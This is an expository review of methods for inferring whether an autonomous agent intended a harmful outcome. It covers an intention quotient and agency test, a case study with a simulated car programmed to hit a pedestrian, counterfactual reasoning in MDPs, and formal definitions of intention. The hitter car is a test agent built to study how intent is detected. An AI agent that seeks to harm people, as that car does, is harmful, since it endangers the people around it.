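The collision takes place in the 120,000-state model of the 60 m street, where a parked truck hides the pedestrian and part of the road is slippery. On a good road, braking lowers the car's speed by 1 or 2 m/s, accelerating raises it by 1 or 2 m/s, and coasting either keeps the speed or lowers it by 1 m/s. Which of the two results occurs is random. On the slippery stretch, braking and accelerating may also have no effect.

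None of the three actions steers the car, so even the most and least dangerous policies can only control its speed and when it reaches the crosswalk. If the agent could also swerve towards or away from the pedestrian, it could do more to cause or prevent a collision, and agency would probably be higher.

The pedestrian prefers to use the crosswalk and to stay out of the car's way. The hesitancy factor sets how readily they step within reach of the car. Its name is misleading because a higher factor means less hesitation. A pedestrian with a factor of 0 never takes the risk, while one with a factor of 1 ignores the car completely.

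The thresholds were 0.5 for agency, and 0.25 and 0.75 for the intention quotient. Cano Córdoba calls them "reasonable arbitrary choices". The scores below also depend on the collision condition in the researchers' code, which was probably narrower than the one they printed.

### From no finding to a finding

The recorded trace had a quotient of 0.73 but agency of only 0.18. The slippery stretch may explain the low agency. The trace has six states, and so five steps. If each step lasts one second, a car with a top speed of 5 m/s covers at most 25 m over the trace. The slippery stretch was also 25 m long, so the car may have had poor grip throughout.

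To get more evidence, the researchers kept the recorded positions and speeds and varied five properties of the surroundings.

| Property | Recorded value | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the slippery stretch | 20 m | 10 to 30 m |
| End of the slippery stretch | 45 m | 35 to 55 m |
| Slipperiness factor (1 means not slippery) | 2.5 | 1 to 4 |
| Hesitancy factor | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Truck blocks the view | yes | yes or no |

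They drew values uniformly from these ranges and added the resulting traces in batches of five. The slippery stretch could therefore be from 5 to 45 m long. The next table gives averages over five runs of the procedure, with standard deviations after the ±. The trace counts include the recorded trace.

| Traces | Intention quotient | Agency | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.33 ± 0.02 | 53 ± 16 |
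| 11 | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.03 | 147 ± 42 |
| 16 | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.01 | 227 ± 32 |
| 21 | 0.84 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 318 ± 64 |

With 21 traces, both scores met their thresholds, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues concluded that the car showed evidence of intentionally hitting the pedestrian. The average quotient was above 0.75 from the first batch onwards, so only the low agency score delayed this conclusion. Agency only just reached 0.5 with 21 traces and varied by about 0.01 between runs, so some of the five runs probably needed another batch.

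The margin also depends on whether the average includes the collision state. Without that state, the pooled agencies would be 0.40, 0.53, 0.58 and 0.60, and the investigation would have ended after 11 traces instead of 21.

### The three cars

The car in this analysis was one of three. Cano Córdoba's thesis explains that it is programmed to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian along the way if an opportunity arises. The second car drives recklessly and takes no account of where the pedestrian is. Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe it slightly differently on their poster, as driving as fast as possible and giving very little weight to the pedestrian's safety. The third car drives cautiously.

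| Car | Traces scored | Intention quotient | Agency | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opportunistic hitter | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | intentional |
| reckless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | none |
| cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | non-intentional |

The hitter's scores differ slightly from the earlier ones, presumably because they come from a separate run. For the reckless car, the investigation stopped when it reached its limit of 100 traces.

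On the recorded trace, agency was too low to tell the three cars apart with any confidence. The researchers then plotted the same probabilities for one altered trace with high agency, where the differences between the cars were clear. This is the experiment's best support for using counterfactual traces.

### Does a middling score mean recklessness?

Cano Córdoba suggests that recklessness and negligence can appear as mid-range quotients for a harmful event, especially on counterfactual traces. The argument is that a car with harmful intent pays close attention to the pedestrian, waiting while they are far from the road and acting when they become vulnerable. A reckless car does the same thing wherever the pedestrian is, so it misses some chances to hit them and some chances to avoid them. Its probability of a collision should therefore lie between the extremes.

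This fits the reckless car's 0.53, but indifference doesn't reliably produce a middling quotient. An indifferent car's quotient depends on how dangerous its preferred behaviour is on that street. In the toy crossing, a car that is only in a hurry drives on in both states, so its quotient is 1, the same as that of a car that wants to hit someone. On another street, a fast car might usually be past the crosswalk before the pedestrian reached it, and the same indifference would give a quotient near 0.

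Inferring indifference from a middling score is no safer. A car trained to hit pedestrians may have a quotient of 0.53 because its training ended early, or because it also avoids damage to itself. If agency is the same on every trace, a car can also average 0.53 by scoring 0.90 on half the traces and 0.16 on the other half, which means it seeks collisions in some conditions and avoids them in others. The researchers' scatter plot shows each trace separately, so it is more useful here than the table of averages.

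In criminal law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, whereas negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. The quotient can't distinguish the two because it doesn't measure what the driver was aware of.

The decision rule makes matters worse by returning "not enough evidence" for the reckless car. This car's agency was 0.64, the highest of the three, and its quotient had settled at about 0.53, so there was already plenty of evidence about how it behaves. More traces would only have confirmed the same quotient. It would be clearer to reserve "not enough evidence" for cases of low agency or unstable scores, and to report a stable middling quotient as a separate result, meaning that the car neither maximises nor minimises the chance of a collision.

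In their discussion of the scatter plot, Cano Córdoba and colleagues also say that the reckless car shows evidence of intentionally hitting the pedestrian "in a lower magnitude", which may or may not be enough depending on the thresholds. They therefore treat the same score as weak evidence of intent in one passage and as a sign of recklessness in another. The choice between these readings could matter in court. If a civil court, which applies a lower standard of proof than a criminal one, reduced the upper limit on the quotient from 0.75 to 0.5, the reckless car would count as acting intentionally, although its designers know that it has no interest in hitting anyone. Lowering the limit would change what the finding means as well as how much certainty it requires.

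A more direct test of indifference follows from Cano Córdoba's argument. An investigator who has the car's policy can hold the car's position and speed fixed, move the pedestrian around the model, and see whether the car's action changes. If the action never changes, the car is ignoring the pedestrian, whatever its quotient. If the action does change, the investigator can see whether the car brakes or accelerates as the pedestrian becomes more exposed. The published experiment didn't include this test, because every altered trace kept the pedestrian where they were in the recording.

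### Where the extra agency came from

Agency does not depend on the car's own policy, so its rise from 0.18 to 0.50 must come from the situations the researchers added.

Cano Córdoba reports that agency was generally highest when the slippery stretch was short, the road was less slippery, the pedestrian's hesitancy was high and the truck was absent. The road matters because better grip gives the car more control over its speed. "High hesitancy" probably means a high hesitancy factor, and so a bolder pedestrian, because even the most dangerous car will rarely hit somebody who never steps in front of it.

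The truck is more puzzling because the most and least dangerous policies already account for a hidden pedestrian. Removing the truck should make no difference to those policies unless it also affects how the pedestrian moves or which policies the researchers allowed.

Four of the five ranges are centred on the recorded value, so the sampling made the road worse as often as it made it better. Average agency can still rise because it started so low. If a trace has agency of 0.18, that figure can fall by at most 0.18 but rise by up to 0.65, because the maximum for a six-state trace that ends in a collision is 5/6.

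The way agency rose is harder to explain. Multiplying each pooled average by its number of traces gives a running total, and subtracting the previous total gives each batch's contribution. The first batch contributed $6 \times 0.33 - 0.18 = 1.80$, or 0.36 per trace. The second contributed $11 \times 0.44 - 6 \times 0.33 = 2.86$, or 0.57 per trace.

| Batch of five traces | Average agency | Seconds |
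|---|---|---|
| first | 0.36 | 53 |
| second | 0.57 | 94 |
| third | 0.57 | 80 |
| fourth | 0.56 | 91 |

If the researchers drew all the traces uniformly from the same ranges, every batch should have about the same average. Rounding in the published figures could shift the second batch's average by less than 0.02. Chance is also unlikely to explain the difference, because the figures are averages over five runs, and agency after the first batch varied between runs by only about 0.02.

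The gap between the two averages affects the outcome. If every batch had been like the first, pooled agency would have stayed below 0.36 and the investigation would never have reached a finding about the car. With batches like the later ones, pooled agency would have reached $(0.18 + 5 \times 0.57)/6 = 0.505$ after one batch, and the investigation would have ended with six traces.

The comparison of the three cars shows a similar pattern. Excluding the recorded trace, average agency was 0.54 over the hitter's 20 altered traces, 0.51 over the cautious car's 25 and 0.64 over the reckless car's 99, although all three averages should estimate the same quantity. If the true average were 0.64, one batch would usually have been enough for a finding about the hitter or the cautious car, but the hitter needed four batches and the cautious car needed five.

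The program may have favoured traces with high agency after the first batch. The general method permits this, although the description of the experiment mentions only uniform sampling. The computing times fit this explanation, since scoring extra candidates and discarding some of them would take longer. The first batch took 53 seconds, even though this probably included scoring the recorded trace, and the later ones took 80 to 94. But the times varied a lot between runs, so this is weak evidence. The ranges may instead have changed between batches, or the published table may contain a mistake. Before relying on these numbers, it would be worth checking the paper's code repository to see how the program drew the later batches.

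None of this suggests that the hitter was a careful car. Its quotient was already 0.78 after the first batch, and the researchers know what they programmed it to do. But the procedure, applied as described, might not have gathered enough agency to support the finding.

### The problem with stopping at a threshold

The procedure stops as soon as the scores support a finding, so each batch adds another chance that random variation will produce one. Suppose a car's true average quotient over all the permitted situations is 0.72, just too low for a finding of intentional behaviour. Suppose also that agency is always sufficient and that the quotients of single traces vary around the average with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average of the first five traces will then exceed 0.75 about one time in four, and a limit of 100 traces allows about 20 such checks. If the investigator instead calculated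 the average only once, over 100 traces, it would exceed 0.75 about one time in 700.

The rule also favours reaching a finding. If an early batch supports a finding by chance, the investigation ends before later batches can correct it, whereas sampling continues if the batch supports no finding. Over many investigations, borderline cars will therefore receive too many findings, in both directions.

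This probably did little harm to the quotients in the published experiment. The hitter's 0.86, the reckless car's 0.53 and the cautious car's 0.14 are all well clear of both limits. The stopping rule was based on the agency score, which ended at 0.52 and 0.50 for the two cars that received findings. A rule that stops on reaching a threshold tends to produce values just above it, so these scores are poor estimates of average agency over the whole range of situations.

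The simplest remedy is to choose the number of traces in advance, score them all, and compare the averages with the thresholds once. The researchers' ordinary computer, with a Core i5 processor and 16 GB of memory, needed about 15 seconds per trace, so 100 traces would take about 25 minutes. An investigator could also replace random sampling with a regular grid. Five starting points for the slippery stretch, five end points, four levels of slipperiness, five levels of hesitancy and two settings for the truck make 1,000 combinations, which would take between four and five hours. A grid would remove any suspicion that the result came from lucky sampling, although the parties could still disagree about the ranges.

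If the investigator does sample at random, they should also fix the random seed, the number the computer uses to generate its random choices. Otherwise, a party that dislikes the result can rerun the program until it gets a better one. An investigator who wants to stop early when the answer is obvious needs intervals that stay valid when the results are checked repeatedly, like those Kueffner and colleagues use for simulated runs.

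### A test with known answers

The researchers made both the cars and the recorded trace by hand. This is reasonable for a demonstration, which is how Cano Córdoba presents the experiment in the thesis, noting that the findings agree with how the researchers designed the cars and that a more thorough validation would need human participants. Participants would watch different agents and judge their intentions, and the researchers would measure how closely those judgements match the scores. The thesis leaves that study to others. No other group appears to have run it or repeated the collision experiment.

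Human judgements would show whether the quotient matches what people ordinarily mean by intention, which matters if a court is going to rely on it. They would be less useful for checking whether the method is right about a particular car, because people can misread a machine too. I think a blind experiment would be better for that. One team would train many cars with different rewards, including hurried cars, half-trained hitters and careful cars with bad sensors, and a second team would apply the method without knowing which car was which. Three cars on one street are too few to estimate how often the method would wrongly attribute intent to a harmless car, and they did not include the cars most likely to be misjudged, such as a hurried car on a street where speed is the main danger.

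## Asking what would have happened in the run that was recorded

Altered traces show how an agent behaves in situations like the recorded one, but not whether this particular collision would still have happened if the car had braked, with the same ice under its tyres and the same pedestrian making the same jump. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) illustrates the difference with two questions a driver might ask. The first, "What if I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?", is about the effect of braking in general, and repeated trials can answer it. The second, "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?", is about a single run whose outcome the driver already knows.

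Every probability in the intention test is of the first kind. In the toy model, driving on in *near* on a wet road leads to a hit with probability 0.9, whatever happened to this particular car. Courts often need an answer of the second kind. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) gives the example of medical malpractice, where a claimant has to show that they would have avoided the injury if the doctor had met the standard of care.

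### Holding luck fixed

To keep the luck of a run the same, the investigator needs a variable for it. A structural causal model is a set of equations that fixes every variable from its causes and from unobserved noise. For an MDP, the equations are

$$S_{t+1} = f(S_t, A_t, U_t), \qquad A_t = \pi(S_t),$$

where $S_t$ is the state at step $t$, $A_t$ is the action and $U_t$ is the noise. The noise covers everything that the state and action leave open, such as the grip of the tyres at that moment. Once $U_t$ has a value, the next state is certain.

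Judea Pearl's procedure for counterfactuals has three steps. The investigator infers the noise from the record (abduction), changes the action (action), and recomputes the outcome with the inferred noise (prediction). *Causal temporal reasoning for Markov decision processes* (Kazemi, Lally and Paoletti, 2025) gives the example of a robot whose next position is its current position plus its movement plus noise. In the last step of the recorded run, the robot chose not to move from (0.8, 1.75) but ended up at (1.3, 2.1), inside an unsafe region, so the noise was (0.5, 0.35). The researchers recovered the noise of the earlier steps the same way, changed two of the three movements, and found that the robot would have ended safely at (0.9, 1.4).

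In an MDP, the record usually narrows down the value of the noise but doesn't determine it exactly. Suppose the toy car was in *near* on the wet road, drove on, and hit the pedestrian. Suppose also that the noise is a random number between 0 and 1, and that the car hits the pedestrian whenever this number is below the probability of a hit for the chosen action.

1. The car drove on and hit the pedestrian, so the number was below 0.9. Any value from 0 to 0.9 is equally likely.
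2. The investigator replaces driving on with braking, for which the probability of a hit is 0.5.
3. Braking would have led to a hit if the number was below 0.5, which has probability $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$.

The answer is slightly higher than the ordinary 0.5 because the collision rules out the luckiest tenth of cases.

### Why the MDP does not settle the answer

The rule connecting the number to the outcome was an assumption. Braking could equally well lead to a hit when the number is *above* 0.5. Braking would still lead to a hit half the time, so the MDP would be the same, but the answer would change to $(0.9 - 0.5)/0.9 \approx 0.44$.

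The choice of rule can matter much more than this. Suppose a car can swerve left or right, and each swerve hits the pedestrian with probability 0.5. The car swerved left and hit them. If the pedestrian jumps left or right at random and the car hits them when it swerves the same way, swerving right would certainly have missed. If the tyres lose their grip half the time and the car then slides straight ahead into the pedestrian, swerving right would certainly have hit them too. If each side of the road has its own independent patch of ice, swerving right would have hit them with probability 0.5. All three mechanisms produce the same MDP. More trials can't distinguish them, because each trial shows the result of only one swerve. Evidence about the mechanism, such as video of the pedestrian or tyre marks, might distinguish them.

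The MDP does limit the possible answers. If the recorded action had probability $p$ of causing the event and the alternative had probability $q$, the chance that the event would still have happened is between

$$\max\left(0, \frac{p + q - 1}{p}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \min\left(1, \frac{q}{p}\right).$$

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) derives limits equivalent to these when it makes no assumptions about how actions share noise. The table shows these limits for the toy state *near* and for the swerving car. Its last column uses the Gumbel-max model, a popular causal model.

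| Recorded action, which led to a hit | Alternative | Chance of a hit anyway, any causal model | Gumbel-max model |
|---|---|---|---|
| drove on, wet road (0.9) | brake (0.5) | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.56 |
| braked, wet road (0.5) | drive on (0.9) | 0.80 to 1 | 1 |
| drove on, dry road (0.9) | brake (0.1) | 0 to 0.11 | 0.11 |
| braked, dry road (0.1) | drive on (0.9) | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| swerved left (0.5) | swerve right (0.5) | 0 to 1 | 1 |

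The fourth row is a problem for accident investigations. A car that brakes on a dry road and still hits somebody has been very unlucky, and the MDP doesn't specify what would have happened, with the same bad luck, if the car had driven on. In general, the less likely the recorded event was, the less we can determine from the probabilities alone about what would have happened under a different action.

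### The Gumbel-max model

Most work on counterfactuals in MDPs gets a single answer by choosing one causal model. Oberst and Sontag proposed the usual choice. Their model gives each possible next state $s'$ a score and moves to the state with the highest:

$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s'} \big[\log P(s' \mid S_t, A_t) + G_{s'}\big].$$

Each $G_{s'}$ is an independent random number from the Gumbel distribution, which a computer can generate as $-\log(-\log u)$ from a uniform random number $u$. With this distribution, each state is selected with exactly the probability the MDP assigns it. To answer a counterfactual question, the computer draws many sets of these numbers and discards those that would not have produced the recorded transition. It then reuses the remaining sets with the transition probabilities of the alternative action.

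Oberst and Sontag wanted to rule out arbitrary answers. In their example, four outcomes have probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second one occurs. Another action would have changed the probabilities to 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose the noise is a number between 0 and 1, and the outcomes occupy consecutive stretches of that range in order. The number must have been between 0.25 and 0.5, so the other action would have led to the third outcome. This is strange because the other action makes the third outcome less likely and leaves the second as likely as before. If the last two stretches swap places, the answer becomes the fourth outcome.

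The Gumbel-max model avoids this because it satisfies counterfactual stability. Suppose outcome $i$ occurred, and the alternative action changes the probabilities from $p$ to $p'$. A different outcome $j$ could have occurred instead only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i}.$$

Stability means that the outcome stays the same unless the alternative action makes some other outcome more likely relative to the recorded one. A car that braked on the wet road and hit the pedestrian would certainly have hit them if it had driven on, which seems reasonable. The swerving car would also certainly have hit the pedestrian if it had swerved right, because the probabilities don't change, but this is correct only if the tyres slipped and wrong if the pedestrian jumped. Stability is an assumption about the world, and Oberst and Sontag point out that it can't be tested with data.

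When the only outcomes are a hit and a miss, the assumption also favours a manufacturer defending its car, because the Gumbel-max model always gives the upper limit in the table, which is the greatest chance that the collision would have happened anyway. An investigator who uses the model should therefore report the full range as well.

A counterfactual also inherits any errors in the MDP. Oberst and Sontag tested their method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes, then learned an MDP and a treatment policy from the remaining data. All the patients in one group, 10% of the sample, had died, and the counterfactuals suggested that the learned policy would have saved most of them. In reality, the policy was worse than the original treatment. For one of these patients, it would have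 stopped treatment while their glucose was dangerously low. The method was still useful for finding the mistake, because a doctor could compare each predicted recovery with the patient's full chart.

### Changing an early action

Changing an early action can change later states, so the investigator has to follow the altered run step by step. Suppose the toy car drove on in both *far* and *near* on the wet road and hit the pedestrian. The next table gives the chance that the collision would still have happened, over all causal models that fit the MDP.

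| Change to the run | Chance of a collision anyway |
|---|---|
| brake only in *near* | 0.44 to 0.56 |
| brake only in *far* | 0.11 to 0.22 |
| brake in both | 0.05 to 0.12 |

For the second row, braking in *far* would still have led to *near* with a probability between 0.11 and 0.22. The car would then have been in the recorded state and repeated its recorded action with the same luck, so a hit would have been certain. The decision in *far* therefore made more difference to this collision than the decision in *near*, whichever causal model is right.

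In larger models, the altered run may soon have little in common with the record. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the record can then lose all influence under the Gumbel-max model. Gumbel-max attaches a separate random number to each possible next state, and the record carries information only about states that could have followed the recorded state and action. If none of those states could follow the altered state and action, the counterfactual probabilities are the ordinary ones from the MDP. The answer then describes cars in general, although it appears to be about this run.

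This could easily happen at the crossing. A state there includes the positions of both the car and the pedestrian, so a car that is several metres further back will reach different states even if the pedestrian does the same thing. The Gumbel-max model would then discard the fact that the pedestrian stepped out in the recorded run, which most people would want to keep. One solution is to give the pedestrian's movement a noise variable separate from the car's, so that the same step can recur wherever the car is.

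Kazemi and colleagues instead restrict the alternatives. Their strictest rule allows only steps on which the record has some influence, and a looser version requires such influence at least once within the next $k$ steps. They tested the rules on three models:

- In a 4-by-4 grid, the recorded agent fell into a dangerous square at step 3. With $k$ up to 6, no permitted alternative did better. From 7, the agent could reach its goal.
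- In an epidemic that began with one infected person among ten, the recorded policy did nothing. Without any restriction, the best alternative was to vaccinate the infected person immediately, which ended the epidemic but used nothing from the record.
- For a simulated sepsis patient on a catastrophic course, only a loose restriction allowed a better outcome. For one whose treatment was merely suboptimal, $k = 3$ was enough.

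An investigator doesn't need the best alternative policy, but should report when the record stops influencing the altered run.

### Bounds over every compatible causal model

Lally and colleagues proved that the range of answers for a whole MDP can be computed with short formulas for each transition, like the one above. These formulas replace a search that seems impractical, because a complete causal model has to cover every function that assigns a next state to each combination of state and action. The toy model, with four states and two actions, has $4^8 = 65{,}536$ such functions. For the 120,000-state crossing with three actions, the number of functions has more than 1.8 million digits. Across five test settings, computing the bounds was between 4 and 251 times faster than sampling from the Gumbel-max model.

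Their standard formulas assume stability and counterfactual monotonicity. Monotonicity means that, in the altered run, an outcome that occurred can't be less likely than it ordinarily would be, and a possible outcome that did not occur can't be more likely. The Gumbel-max model sometimes violates this. In one example, the recorded transition led to the second of three possible states. Another starting state ordinarily leads to the first with probability 0.4 and the third with probability 0.6. The Gumbel-max model changes these to 0.35 and 0.65, though the record gives no obvious reason to favour the third state.

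Monotonicity can also be wrong. If the pedestrian jumped left and a left swerve hit them, then a right swerve *is* less likely than usual to hit them. Lally and colleagues let users drop either assumption, and doing so loses little precision in most of their tests. The table gives the average width of the bounds, excluding transitions that the bounds rule out.

| Test setting | Both assumptions | No assumptions |
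|---|---|---|
| grid, fairly predictable | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| grid, very unpredictable | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| sepsis | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| frozen lake | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| aircraft | 0.18 | 0.19 |

For an accident, where the mechanism is often in dispute, the wider bounds are the safer choice.

The researchers also used the bounds to find policies that would have done well even under the least favourable causal model. In the unpredictable grid, these policies had an average worst-case reward of −81, compared with −230 for policies chosen with the Gumbel-max model. In the sepsis model, the figures were 1,660 and −85. A claim that another course of action would have gone better can depend heavily on the choice of causal model.

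So far, the probabilities in the MDP have been exact. A follow-up paper, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), also allows for errors in estimating them. Suppose the investigator knows only that the probability of a hit after braking on the wet road is between 0.4 and 0.6. The range for the chance that braking would still have led to the recorded collision then widens from 0.44–0.56 to 0.33–0.67.

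More data can remove only part of this uncertainty. An experiment in the predictable grid bounded the reward that an optimal policy would have earned in recorded runs of a worse one. With 10,000 simulated runs to learn from, the average lower and upper bounds were 183 and 398. With a million, they were 241 and 389, close to the 249 and 387 obtained when the MDP is known exactly. More runs would not close the remaining gap between the bounds, because it comes from uncertainty about the causal model.

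The follow-up also corrects how the earlier paper's formula handles ties. At a tie, as in the swerving example, the definition of stability makes the collision certain, but the earlier formula allows any probability from 0.5 to 1. The later formula gives exactly 1.

Lally and colleagues use the new bounds to find the fewest changes to the recorded actions that would have guaranteed a chosen average reward. In one grid run that ended in a fire, changing one action would have avoided the fire in most cases, but the agent would not have reached its goal. With two changes, it would have reached the goal in over 60% of cases. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed. Searching for the fewest changes resembles searching for an actual cause, which is a smallest set of actions whose change, with the other actions held fixed, would have changed the outcome. Finding an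 actual cause requires knowing the causal model and the noise, so the researchers instead require an improvement on average under every model that fits.

### Order of events, and agents that write text

Some questions concern the order of events or what would have happened after the recording stopped. The 2025 paper by Kazemi and colleagues introduces PCFTL, a formal language for such questions. For example, an investigator can ask whether a car that had switched to a different policy ten steps before the end of the record would have had at least a 0.9 probability of staying clear of pedestrians until it reached its destination. For the period the record covers, the method uses the Gumbel-max model to account for chance events in the recorded run. After that, it uses the ordinary transition probabilities. The method therefore suits near misses, where nobody is hurt during the recording but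 the car ends up in a dangerous position.

The researchers tested the method on four small grid tasks. The recorded agent had trained for 10 million steps and the alternative for only 200. Each time, sampling at most 50 runs was enough to conclude that the alternative would have had less than a 0.9 probability of completing the task.

If the agent itself acts at random, its choices need noise variables too. This is a problem for agents built on language models, which choose their words at random. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) describe a text game in which an agent meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. If the bear were a lion and option 2 meant facing it, applying the Gumbel-max model to the text would make that option more likely, because the agent chose "2" before. Pona and colleagues instead describe each action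 by its meaning, such as cautious or courageous, infer the noise behind that meaning, and then look for actions that fit. Cautious options then become more likely. The method needs only samples of the agent's output, but somebody has to choose the categories. An investigator who sorted actions into "harmful" and "harmless" intentions would be assuming part of the answer.

### Causation and intention

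Whether the agent's choice made the difference in a run is a question of causation. It is related to the scores of the intention test, but a high score on one does not guarantee a high score on the other. Suppose the investigator knows only that a run starting in state $s$ ended in the event. The chance that the safest comparison policy would have prevented it is at least

$$\frac{P_\pi(s) - P_{\min}(s)}{P_\pi(s)} = \frac{\rho(s)\,\sigma(s)}{P_\pi(s)}.$$

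This follows from the upper limit above, with the agent's policy as the recorded choice and the safest policy as the alternative. The numerator is the intention quotient times agency, but the denominator is the probability of the event under the agent's policy, which can be small. An example with two invented cars shows the consequences.

| Car | Lowest | Agent's | Highest | Quotient | Chance that the safest policy would have prevented the collision |
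|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 1 |
| B | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.06 to 0.17 |

Under the case study's thresholds, Car A's agency is high enough and its quotient low enough to find that its behaviour was non-intentional. Yet the safest policy would certainly have prevented the collision, so Car A's choices determined whether it happened. Car B did everything it could to hit the pedestrian, but the collision would probably have happened anyway. Car B's agency in this state is too low for a finding, though traces with changed surroundings might make one possible.

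An intended attempt can also fail. If the toy car drives on in *near* and the pedestrian jumps clear, the car was still acting towards a collision, although there is none to explain. Its quotient in *near* is 1, the same as after a hit.

Chance events in the recorded run shouldn't change the intention quotient, because the car chose its action before anybody could know whether the tyres would grip or which way the pedestrian would jump. If the analysis shows that braking would have failed in this run, that may reduce the car's causal responsibility, but it doesn't make continuing to drive any more careful, because braking was still the better choice given the information available.

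To test causation, the investigator also has to decide which alternative policy to compare with the car's. The safest policy may stop for a pedestrian nobody could have seen, a standard almost any driver would fail. The malpractice test compares the doctor's conduct with the standard of care, so the closest equivalent for a car is a policy that drives as a reasonably careful driver would. If such a policy has a 0.15 chance of a collision, the investigator can no longer be certain that it would have prevented Car A's collision. The chance that it would have could be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.

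## Telling an aim from a side effect or a mistake

Even when a car's choice clearly caused a collision, the car may have made that choice for some other purpose. The intention quotient cannot always show this, because the behaviour that makes a collision most likely may also be the best way to achieve something harmless.

### The courier and the rammer

Suppose a pedestrian is crossing directly ahead of a car, which hits them with probability 0.4 if it drives fast and 0.05 if it drives slowly. One car, the courier, has learned only to arrive early, while another, the rammer, has learned only to hit people. Both drive fast, so both have a quotient of $(0.4 - 0.05)/(0.4 - 0.05) = 1$.

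Agency here is 0.35, which is too low for a finding under the case study's thresholds, so the investigator would look for situations where agency is higher. If the pedestrian were bolder, the probability of a hit might be 0.7 when driving fast and still 0.05 when driving slowly. Agency rises to 0.65, both cars still drive fast, and both now show "evidence of intentional behaviour". More traces of this kind would only make the wrong finding about the courier look better supported.

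If the pedestrian is in a side lane instead, the car can hit them only by swerving. The probability of a hit is 0.4 if the car swerves and 0 if it stays on course. The courier stays on course, because swerving would delay it, and scores 0. The rammer swerves and scores 1.

The investigator should therefore choose situations in which the rival aims call for different actions. Before observing the agent's behaviour, the investigator can find the best policy in the model for each candidate aim and compute the probability of the event under it. With the pedestrian ahead, the best policy for arriving early and the best policy for hitting someone both give a probability of 0.4, so the difference is zero even though agency is 0.35. In the side lane, the difference is 0.4. Cano Córdoba and colleagues allow the investigator to favour traces with high agency, but favouring traces with a large difference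 between rival aims would distinguish these cars better.

Timing can also distinguish the rammer from the courier in a model without steering, such as the one in the published case study. If a fast car would pass the crossing before the pedestrian reaches it, the rammer has to slow down and wait, while the courier has no reason to.

It also helps to report the side-lane score separately. Pooling it with the bold-pedestrian situation would give the courier a quotient of $0.65/(0.65 + 0.4) = 0.62$, which supports no finding and hides that the courier ignored an easy chance to hit someone. The comparison can only distinguish between the aims on the list. For example, a car trying to reach a shop in the side lane would swerve too.

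### Guaranteeing the outcome

Another counterfactual test, which needs no list of rival aims, is to suppose that the outcome will happen anyway and ask whether the agent would still have a reason to act. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. She would stop if the plants were sure to grow without her, so she waters them to make them grow.

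Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, made this idea precise for an agent that maximises expected utility. Their definition has two steps. An agent *intends to affect* some variables $O$ by doing action $a$ if there is a set of variables $O'$ that contains $O$ and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[u \mid a] \ \le\ \max_{a' \in \text{REF}(a)} \mathbb{E}[u \mid a',\ O' \text{ as it would be under } a],$$

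while no smaller part of $O'$ does. Here $u$ is the agent's utility and $\text{REF}(a)$ is a reference set of alternative actions. The inequality means that once the variables in $O'$ are sure to turn out as $a$ would have made them, some alternative is at least as good as $a$.

Under the second step, the agent *intends to bring about* a particular value of $O$ if it intends to affect $O$, that value is possible under $a$, and no other possible value has a higher expected utility. For example, a surgeon who removes part of a lung to treat cancer operates to affect whether the patient lives, but does not intend the patient's death, even if the patient dies.

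A case from Ward and colleagues shows how the first step excludes side effects. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose Bob values the payout at 100 and the garage at 60, so he gains 40 from the fire.

- If Bob got the payout without a fire, he would have 100, which is better than 40. He intends the payout.
- If Alice's car were destroyed without a fire, Bob would gain nothing by leaving the garage alone, so he would still burn it. He doesn't intend to destroy the car.
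- Guaranteeing the payout and the car's destruction together would also stop him, but the payout alone is enough. The rule against unnecessary variables therefore removes the car.

The larger set $O'$ accounts for mixed motives. Someone may give to charity to help people, to look generous and to pay less tax. If one of these benefits were guaranteed whether or not they gave, they might still give to get the others, but they would not give if all three were guaranteed.

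The result depends on the reference set here, just as it depends on the comparison policies in the MDP test. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a philanthropist can fund five schools and four clinics, fund two schools and five clinics, or do nothing. Each school or clinic is worth 1, and either programme costs 1 to run. The philanthropist picks the first programme, which has a utility of 8. If the reference set contains both alternatives, guaranteeing the five schools would raise the second programme's utility to 9, making it the better choice, so the definition implies that the philanthropist intended to support only schools. If the set contains only doing nothing, the definition implies that they intended to support both schools and clinics.

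The same paper defines blameworthiness separately from intention. If we ignore the cost of the alternatives, an action's blameworthiness for an outcome is the largest amount by which another action would have reduced the outcome's probability. For both the courier and the rammer, driving fast towards the pedestrian has a blameworthiness of $0.4 - 0.05 = 0.35$, which is also the numerator of the intention quotient. The quotient therefore has more in common with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blame than with their definition of intention, which depends on what the agent values.

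### From the agent's reasons to its behaviour

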